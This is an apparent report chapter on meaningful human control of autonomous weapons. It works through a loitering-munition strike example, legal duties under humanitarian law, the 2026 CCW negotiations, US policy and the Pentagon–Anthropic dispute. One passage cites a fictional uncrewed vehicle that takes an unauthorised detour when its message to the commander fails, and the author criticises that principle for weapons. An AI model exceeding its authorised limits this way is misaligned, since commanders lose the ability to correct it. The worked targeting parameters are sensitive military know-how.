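To see what setting each limit involves, suppose a surveillance drone has spotted two mobile air-defence radars in a clearing 900 metres from a civilian road. A commander plans to send a loitering munition, which carries one warhead and will take 15 minutes to arrive. The munition proposes a target only if it receives the signal of that model of radar and its camera records a vehicle of the right shape.

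| Limit | Setting | What the commander must know | What could change after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | One model of radar, identified by both signal and shape | Which civilian transmitters and vehicles resemble it | The enemy switches the radar off or sets up a decoy |
| Area | A square of 4 km², at least 400 metres from the road | Where the road and houses are, and how accurate the navigation is | Jamming makes the navigation less accurate |
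| Duration | 20 minutes of searching | When people use the road and the nearby fields | A road closure sends traffic past the clearing |
| Effects | One attack with a small warhead | How far the fragments are dangerous | Somebody parks beside the radar |
| Surroundings | No launch if the drone sees civilians in the square | Who lives or works there, including under the trees | People come out of the wood or turn off the road |
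| Supervision | An operator must approve the attack | Whether the link reaches the clearing | Hills or jamming cut the link |

The 400-metre margin covers the worst case, in which three distances add up in the direction of the road. The munition's estimate of its position may be wrong by up to 200 metres, and its fragments are dangerous up to 100 metres away. If the radar vehicle drives off at 36 kilometres an hour during the ten-second dive, it travels another 100 metres.

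When limiting how long the munition may search, the commander has to count from the last look at the square, not from the start of the search. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the square independently of one another, on average once every three hours, and the surveillance drone leaves when the munition takes off. If the munition flies for 15 minutes and then searches for 20, the chance that at least one vehicle has arrived by the end of the search is 1 − e^(−35/180), or about 18 per cent. With a two-hour search, it would be about 53 per cent. If the drone stayed until the munition arrived, the chance for the 20-minute search would fall to about 11 per cent.

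Boulanin and colleagues consider that an attack begins when somebody activates the weapon, because from then on it endangers anything in its area that fits the target description. Before launch, the commander therefore has to judge the whole 20 minutes that the weapon will be active, including the chance that a farmer arrives in the nineteenth minute.

Requiring approval before the dive also gives the operator time to check the area around the radar. If the operator could only cancel a dive that had already begun, they would have ten seconds in total. Suppose the video arrives one second late, the command takes another second to reach the munition, and the munition needs three seconds to pull up. The operator would then have five seconds to notice a person beside the radar and react.

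The mission ends as soon as one of these things happens:

- the munition attacks a radar vehicle with the operator's approval;
- 20 minutes of searching have passed;
- the operator or commander cancels the mission;
- the link has been down for 30 seconds;
- the munition's estimate of its own navigation error exceeds 200 metres.

If the munition has not attacked by then, it disarms itself and comes down in a marsh that the surveillance drone checked before launch. The marsh has to be large, since the munition may be coming down because its navigation has become unreliable.

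Suppose the software has an undiscovered fault and mistakes a farmer's mobile weather radar for a military one. The commander could not have planned for this, but the limits still help. According to the exposure formula, the munition is less likely to encounter a weather radar if it searches a small area for a short time. It can also attack only once, and the operator may recognise the trailer carrying the radar.

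### Matching control to the weapon and the place

The commander in this example decided how much supervision the mission needed. Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, want states to decide this in advance. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), they reject a single rule for all weapons. They think the Dutch government's approach, in which humans exercise control when planning an attack, is too permissive for a weapon that looks for targets of opportunity among civilians. But they also think a strict rule for every weapon would be excessive for defences against rockets.

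They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- Level 1: a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- Level 2: software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
- Level 3: software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
- Level 4: the weapon selects and attacks, but a person can override it.
- Level 5: the weapon selects and attacks with no further human involvement after planning or activation.

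By default, a weapon would have to operate at level 1 or 2. States could agree on "if-then" rules for exceptions, based on the weapon's task, where it is used and how it works. Level 3 might be acceptable for targets that planners have already identified and mapped, or in a structured setting where a person confirms that no civilians are present. Level 4 might be acceptable for defending occupied sites and vehicles, as Iron Dome does. Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming would all be reasons for more human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control.

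The radar mission is at level 3 because the operator must approve the attack. It might qualify for an exception, since the commander has located the radars and checked for civilians. But the radars can move and the munition loiters, so the model, strictly applied, would probably require the operator to choose the target. If the munition attacked by default when its link failed, the mission would be at level 5.

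Boulanin and colleagues are slightly more permissive. They accept that a weapon used only against objects might need no supervision in some narrow circumstances, if the other limits make the user certain enough that it will not endanger protected people or objects. The disagreement is about whether reliable limits are enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to prevent unlawful attacks, keep people accountable, and ensure that a person makes the decisions that affect life and property. Better limits could help with the first two aims, but they would not satisfy someone who thinks the third requires a person to decide on each target.

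The default is sensible because anyone who wants less human control has to justify it. Level 4 is less convincing for the fastest weapons. A protection system on a vehicle may have to fire at an incoming rocket in a fraction of a second. The crew can switch it off beforehand, but they cannot realistically veto a shot, so in practice it operates at level 5. A rule that reflected this would permit some level 5 weapons against rockets and missiles and rely on limits to protect people nearby.

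### Writing the limits into a directive

Patients can use an advance care directive to record which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide. In an earlier paper also called *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems that will be out of contact or act too fast, or too slowly, for people to follow.

A team including the commander, legal advisers and technical experts would prepare the directive. They would work through possible missions in simulation, slowing down fast engagements and speeding up slow ones so that people could understand each decision. The commander in charge would sign the directive. More senior commanders would generally also have to understand it, though perhaps only from a summary, and accept ultimate responsibility for deploying the system.

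The directive would describe the weapon's abilities and vulnerabilities, the conditions it may operate in, the missions it may carry out and the limits that apply. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for each function, safety procedures and what the system must log. The software would have to act within those limits, and the signature would link its actions to a named person. For the radar mission, the directive would contain the settings in the table and the conditions that end the mission.

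Under Devitt's proposal, the system compares what its sensors record with the scenarios in the directive. Devitt leaves the specific operational limits to each state and gives no general rule for events that match no scenario. She acknowledges much evidence that advance care directives in medicine are not linked to the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition can change quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility beforehand. She replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for.

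A patient's directive carries less weight if doctors withheld important facts, and Devitt applies the same standard to commanders. If the developers knew that a weapon mistakes harvesters for tanks but did not tell the commander, the commander's approval was not properly informed. If nobody knew about the flaw, the commander's signature does not make the weapon's behaviour more predictable.

Hepworth and colleagues would give the machine more discretion than Devitt, whose directive sets out permitted actions for a range of scenarios. Their version of meaningful human command follows mission command and leaves the machine to work out how to achieve the commander's purpose. In their fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time.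 A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without permission, and the commander approves this afterwards.

That is a good outcome for an ambulance, because waiting for an answer might have killed the soldier, but it would be a bad precedent for a weapon. If the radars had driven away and its link failed, a munition following the same principle might leave its permitted square because the commander's purpose was to destroy them. It would gain freedom just when nobody could correct it. A safer rule is that when events fall outside the directive, the weapon may do less than the commander authorised but never more. If doing less could also lead to deaths, as with an interceptor protecting a ship, the directive has to cover that case explicitly.

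### What limits cost and who can check them

Limits reduce a weapon's military value. Suppose a radar has a 60 per cent chance of still being in the four-square-kilometre search area when the munition arrives, and an area ten times larger would raise this to 90 per cent. A commander who keeps to the smaller area gives up a third of the possible successes. A second launch after a new sighting would raise the chance of finding a radar to 84 per cent, if the two chances are independent. But it would use another munition and take more time, and the delay may be unacceptable if the radar is guiding missiles at the army's aircraft.

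Armies have often accepted such drawbacks. In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues found that all existing autonomous weapons operated within strictly defined parameters. That finding predates much of the war in Ukraine, where jamming and crew shortages have increased the appeal of giving weapons more freedom. Hepworth and colleagues point out that a weapon that needs constant supervision relies on a communications link, which the enemy can attack.

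Outsiders can rarely check the limits. An inspector who examines a munition in a warehouse cannot see what search area a commander will set next month. Amoroso and Tamburrini want any treaty to include duties of transparency and verification. Inspectors could most easily verify physical limits, such as a fuel tank too small for a two-hour search or a seeker that detects only radar signals. For limits set in software, a commander could deposit a time-stamped copy of the mission settings with an independent office before launch. Investigators could then compare the settings with what happened, although an enemy would have little reason to trust the records.

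Software limits are also easy to loosen. Someone can extend a 20-minute limit to two hours by typing a different number, and a commander under pressure may extend it a little at a time. Armies can make this harder by requiring two people to authorise a change and by reviewing the weapon again after any substantial loosening. Adjustable limits can also be useful, because a commander who learns of a new fault can tighten them the same day. The best arrangement is probably a physical maximum that nobody can exceed in the field, with tighter limits set in software.

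The hardest objection to answer is that all these limits rest on a forecast. The commander expects the road to stay open, the farmers to stay at home and the radars to stay in the clearing. Shorter searches and later checks make the forecast more reliable, and supervision lets someone correct it. A runtime monitor may detect some unfamiliar conditions. But limits on area, time and number of attacks are useful mainly because they still restrict harm when the forecast is wrong.

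### Where limits fail

Limits on target type, area and time are not enough when the targets are people. A soldier may surrender or be wounded, and a civilian may pick up a rifle, in much less than 20 minutes. No measurement of shape or heat can reliably detect these changes. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that anti-personnel weapons are likely to need direct human involvement in all circumstances, through supervision or remote control.

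Control of the surroundings fails in an inhabited town because an attacker can seldom keep everyone away or know who is indoors. Area limits can fail when the munition's navigation is wrong. If an enemy transmits false satellite signals that shift the munition's estimated position by a kilometre, the permitted square moves by a kilometre too. The munition will not shut itself down if its software still calculates a small position error.

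Limiting how many attacks each weapon can make does not limit the total when many are launched. A hundred munitions that may each attack once can make 100 attacks in the same valley, and they may all have the same fault. A commander therefore also needs a limit for the whole operation, such as sending two munitions first and waiting to learn what they hit before sending more.

Limits also do not protect civilians from a commander who is willing to harm them. The operators who sent drones towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had already chosen an inhabited place. A smaller search area around the station would have made the attack more predictable, but the people sheltering nearby would still have been in danger.

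## What law and national policy require

A commander sets limits before launch based on a forecast of what the weapon will encounter and do. Under international humanitarian law, the lawfulness of an attack also depends largely on what the attackers could expect beforehand. The less predictable a weapon's behaviour is, the harder it is to say whether an attack with it is lawful.

### The forecast that the law demands

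Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, sets out the main rules for attackers:

- Distinction: they must direct attacks only at military targets, and may not use a means of attack whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
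- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify targets, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one.

A commander who plans to send the anti-tank weapon over farmland therefore has to estimate how many farmers it might kill. The commander can do this knowing the farmers' habits and that the weapon mistakes harvesters for tanks. If nobody has discovered that flaw, the estimate will leave the farmers out. The duty to call off an attack cannot protect them either once the weapon is beyond radio range, because the commander can no longer stop it.

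The law does not require perfect foresight. The CCW's expert group debated this at its last session, which began on 31 August 2026. Singapore's delegate described the legal standard as "prospective and not of perfect prediction", according to an unofficial automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). War crimes tribunals have likewise asked what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. If no reasonable test programme would have revealed the fault, the farmers' deaths may not violate any rule.

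The ICRC told the same session that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself. They must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. On this reading, a commander can comply without watching the munition descend on its target. But a good average record is not enough if the commander cannot say what the weapon is likely to do at the place and time of the attack.

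### Reviewing new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Türkiye are among the states that have not joined the protocol, but the US Department of Defense requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons under its own rules.

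In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, asks whether good test results are enough for such a review if nobody can explain how the system produced them. The system may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons, as the wolf classifier did. Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. They would then have to set thresholds based on what the system does and how bad a mistake would be.

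A reviewer normally considers only the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon, and a change in those circumstances calls for further legal advice. An army can seek that advice when it decides to send a weapon reviewed for desert use to a port, but not when an early harvest changes the circumstances and nobody notices. Boothby also says that testers must have a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system perform badly. Nobody can write such a list for an open environment, so a review can reasonably clear a weapon only for conditions similar to those of its tests.

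Software updates also make it hard to decide when a weapon needs a new legal review. Lawyers may have to repeat the review every few weeks if each retrained recogniser counts as a new weapon, but if none does, a review of the first version could end up covering software that behaves quite differently. After the expert group finished its work, France and the United States both listed the review of modified weapons among the open questions.

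### Whether existing law is enough

States broadly agree that existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In a 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon, autonomous or not, that cannot comply with that law. States disagree about whether to add new rules.

At a preparatory meeting for the CCW's Review Conference in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law was fully applicable and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He called human control an important means of compliance but wanted each state to choose its form. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records the statement. This position has some legal logic. The existing rules cover every kind of weapon, and a commander who sends an unpredictable one into a crowded town already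 risks breaking them. Detailed new rules might also become less suitable as the weapons change over the next decade.

Austria replied at the same meeting that states needed legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". In a joint statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots called for a binding protocol before armies come to depend on these weapons, and wanted states to negotiate it within a year.

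On unpredictability, the case for new rules is stronger than the case against them. Existing law requires states to predict a weapon's effects but lets each state decide how accurate the prediction must be, in reviews it need not publish. If a weapon has passed every test but some of its missions would fall outside the tested conditions, one state's lawyers could approve it and another's could reject it, and both could claim to have applied the same rule. But a treaty that only repeated the duty to anticipate and limit effects would leave states just as free to disagree.

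### What the ICRC would prohibit

The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) sets out how the ICRC would have strengthened the group's draft of July 2026.

That draft already prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. It also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC wanted to keep both provisions and add two others:

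- A ban on weapons that the presence, proximity or contact of a person would trigger, or whose target description represents people.
- A rule restricting all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

It gives three reasons for the first addition. It doubts that such weapons could be used in realistic combat without putting civilians, the wounded and surrendering soldiers at serious risk. Police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary. Armed groups or criminals might also acquire them. The second addition would exclude objects whose status can change, such as a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops.

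Every weapon is unpredictable to some degree, so a ban on "unpredictable" weapons that sets no threshold could cover every weapon or none, depending on who interprets it. The ICRC told the expert group that the draft's measures of control set no maximum area or duration.

States could set a maximum error rate, as Boothby suggests, which would at least make weapons reviews comparable. But a weapon could meet that threshold in tests and still behave unpredictably in a new situation. Stop Killer Robots thinks simulation can indicate only how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave.

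A threshold based on evidence would suit the problem better. States could agree that an army may use a weapon only in conditions where it can show, from tests or experience, how the weapon behaves. The army would have to justify any use outside those conditions, and not knowing how the weapon would behave in a new environment would count against using it there. People would still disagree about whether two environments are similar enough, but tests could help settle the disagreement.

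The proposed ban on targeting people is easier to apply, because a reviewer can check what the weapon's target description represents. It is also harder for armies to accept, because a weapon that could attack only vehicles would be of little use against infantry. An army might use artillery instead, which can also kill soldiers who are trying to surrender.

### What the expert group agreed

The CCW's expert group had a mandate from 2023 to draft the elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be legally binding. It met for 30 days over three years, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its report by consensus at a closing meeting that began on the evening of 4 September 2026.

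The report describes autonomous weapons by what they can do. Shortly before its adoption, the chair explained that whether a system counted as an autonomous weapon would not depend on its main function or its designers' purpose, according to a United Nations transcript. A weapon also counts if its users choose only a category of target and leave the system to pick objects within it. It does not count if the people planning the attack have chosen the particular group of targets, such as one formation. The American directive distinguishes between a formation of tanks and a model of tank in much the same way.

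The phrase "human judgement and control" was more contentious, and during the last session it became "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that people must continuously control a weapon while it operates. Britain argued that human mechanisms could be just one part of a wider set of controls, as long as people make the judgements the law requires. Portugal wanted control to be inherently human.

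The new word order could let someone count a software limit as "control" even if no person is involved at that moment. But the text also says that people exercise control directly or indirectly, so the difference is smaller than it looks. A commander who fixes a munition's search area and duration can therefore claim indirect control. The strength of that claim depends on how well the commander can foresee the munition's effects inside the area. The chair's summary includes a similar condition, basing its measures for reducing risk on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

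Delegates also disagreed about practical control measures, such as limits on targets, area and duration. The ICRC said all of them were necessary and that armies already applied them to existing weapons. Canada did not regard them as existing obligations or as requirements that must all be met together. Bangladesh warned that wording such as "can limit" could make essential safeguards optional.

Singapore objected to a proposal that people should keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system", pointing out that an air defence crew may have only seconds. That objection is sound for missile defence, as the earlier time budget showed, but much weaker for a munition that searches a valley for 20 minutes.

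Several states thought the final report had lost too much. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. France listed what the experts still had to work on:

- legal reviews of modified systems;
- limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters;
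- the technical details of testing;
- ways of putting accountability into practice.

All four are relevant to novel situations. For example, a weapon that can widen its own search area may end up operating in conditions its commander did not assess, without anyone deciding that it should.

The report creates no new legal duties. Türkiye recorded its understanding that "control and human judgment" set no standard beyond existing humanitarian law and that "must" in the text only reflected obligations states already had. The report's main value is that the United States, Russia, China and India all accepted the same description of these weapons and the same loose statement about control. A government that joined this consensus will find it harder to defend a weapon whose behaviour nobody can foresee or limit.

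### Two more years of talks

Most governments wanted to go further. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, 66 of them parties to the CCW. In October, 163 states supported a resolution in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, calling for negotiations on an instrument. The committee can adopt resolutions by majority but cannot oblige the CCW to act.

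The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries at the November Review Conference wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Several formal meetings that week were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections.

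The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Participants settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The process could produce a binding protocol, a political declaration or no agreement.

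Reactions depended on what people had expected. According to Anews, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

The mandate goes further than the previous one because the group must now produce an instrument instead of a list of elements. But it leaves the most disputed question until the end, when the consensus rule will still apply. Meanwhile, armies will keep buying and using these weapons, and this will influence what governments are willing to give up in 2028.

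### Why some states opposed a treaty mandate

The opponents' reasons varied. Russia argued that existing law is sufficient, and that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce harm to civilians. The United States has also argued that they can reduce harm to civilians. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 American paper, which argued that automated target identification and engagement can let weapons strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". Arkin's case for robots that obey the law rests on a similar hope.

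In September the American delegation stressed that much work remained. It wanted experts to explain in more detail how existing rules apply, and it proposed a mandate of several years, subgroups on particular legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These requests are reasonable, since negotiators will struggle to write a rule about updates to a recognition system if they do not understand how updates change it. But the requests can also be used to justify indefinite delay, which is why Austria said that another mandate only for discussion would not resolve the outstanding issues.

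Security is a further reason. American officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop such weapons if its competitors do. India favoured further deliberation. It said states face different security realities, and asked for a framework that would not stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research. Türkiye opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty, and did not want anyone to read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

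An army that obeys a treaty could lose to one that secretly violates it. This objection is weaker when the treaty sets physical limits that inspectors can check. It is also weaker coming from governments that have promised to keep people in control, because a government that intends to keep that promise gives up less by signing the treaty.

China's position is harder to classify. In September its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and a mandate acceptable to everyone. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The last feature directly concerns unpredictability. But if a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would not cover a drone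 with frozen software or an abort command.

Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate without the opponents, as governments did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums. A separate treaty could contain clearer rules, but it might not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons. Rules acceptable to those armies may require little of them.

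### What American policy requires

The Congressional Research Service points out that American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 lets the armed forces develop and use them if the weapons meet its requirements for human judgement, testing, training and legal review. According to an American paper of August 2018, the "appropriate" level of judgement can differ even between functions of the same weapon.

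Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff carry out the senior review that most new autonomous weapons must pass. The Department of Defense exempts four groups from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles;
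- supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles from objects;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to objects.

None of the exemptions covers an autonomous weapon that targets people. American policy therefore distinguishes between people and objects, as the ICRC does, but uses the distinction to decide who must approve a weapon rather than whether to ban it.

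The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver does not cover the legal reviews that the directive separately requires. Congress requires the department to notify it of any waiver and, within 30 days, of any change to the directive. The department must also report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

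These procedures are more detailed than anything the expert group agreed on. Their weakness is that officials in the department that wants the weapons decide what "appropriate" and "sufficient" mean, and the public cannot see how they decide.

### A directive under revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI that ordered a revision of the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that the Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by early December. It may have changed the policy without publishing the new text, since the law requires it to tell Congress about changes, but not the public.

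The new definitions could matter as much as the new rules. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones are allowed to hunt for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected. Under a broad definition, the swarm would still count as semi-autonomous and avoid senior review, even though nobody had assessed the places where the tanks were hiding.

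In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine, its official procedure for choosing what to attack, without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report. A chapter on the future describes a future move from humans who start actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says that the speed of war and the advances of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

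The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, calls for clear ethical guidelines and keeps commanders responsible for the effects of attacks. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may well be true of planned strikes today, but it is not true of Patriot in automatic mode. The doctrine's forecast also shows that the Pentagon does not regard keeping a human in the loop as permanent.

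The Pentagon is also creating a command to use such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a plan to have it partly operational by 1 October 2027. A command with its own commander, career paths and budget will have an interest in what the revised directive permits.

Congress may write parts of the directive into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the version of the 2027 defence authorization bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June. It would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but explain it in more detail. Autonomous weapons would need:

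- supervision by human operators;
- a way for people to intervene or stop the weapon;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- adequate monitoring data for those in control;
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

The bill would also put the senior review into law, set up a database of failures and near misses, and forbid using these technologies to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version would only require the Pentagon to update its policy with many of the same issues in mind. In July it was still uncertain whether the Senate provisions would pass Congress.

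The Senate's list is clearer than the directive, but it is hard to apply to munitions that have no radio link, because nobody can supervise them or take manual control of them. A strict reading of the bill would rule out these munitions, although the same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Under a looser reading, a timer or a self-destruct mechanism might count as supervision, but then the requirement would add little. The database is more clearly useful, because each service could learn from faults that others find.

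### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, came into open conflict over who decides whether a system is reliable enough for autonomous attack. On 9 January Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang describes as unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

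Anthropic was willing to do military work. Its models ran on the Pentagon's classified networks, and American forces used them in operations against Iran. NDTV reports that the company gave two reasons for its limit on weapons: the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and humans should make the final decision to use force. The second reason would still apply if the technology became reliable enough.

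The Pentagon said it should be free to use a model for anything the law allows. A good argument for this is that voters can replace a government but not a supplier's executives. Commanders also need to know that a supplier will not cut off a tool because it objects to an operation. Officials could add that they already keep people in charge of targeting decisions, and that the company was therefore guarding against something they were not doing.

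But "any lawful use" does not settle whether a model is reliable enough, because the law sets no threshold for reliability. The department would decide that through its own tests and reviews, while it is rewriting the policy that governs them and after large cuts to its independent testing office. A supplier may know more than the department about how its model fails in unfamiliar conditions. Even if the government makes the final decision, its reviewers should have to obtain that knowledge and address it before they approve a weapon.
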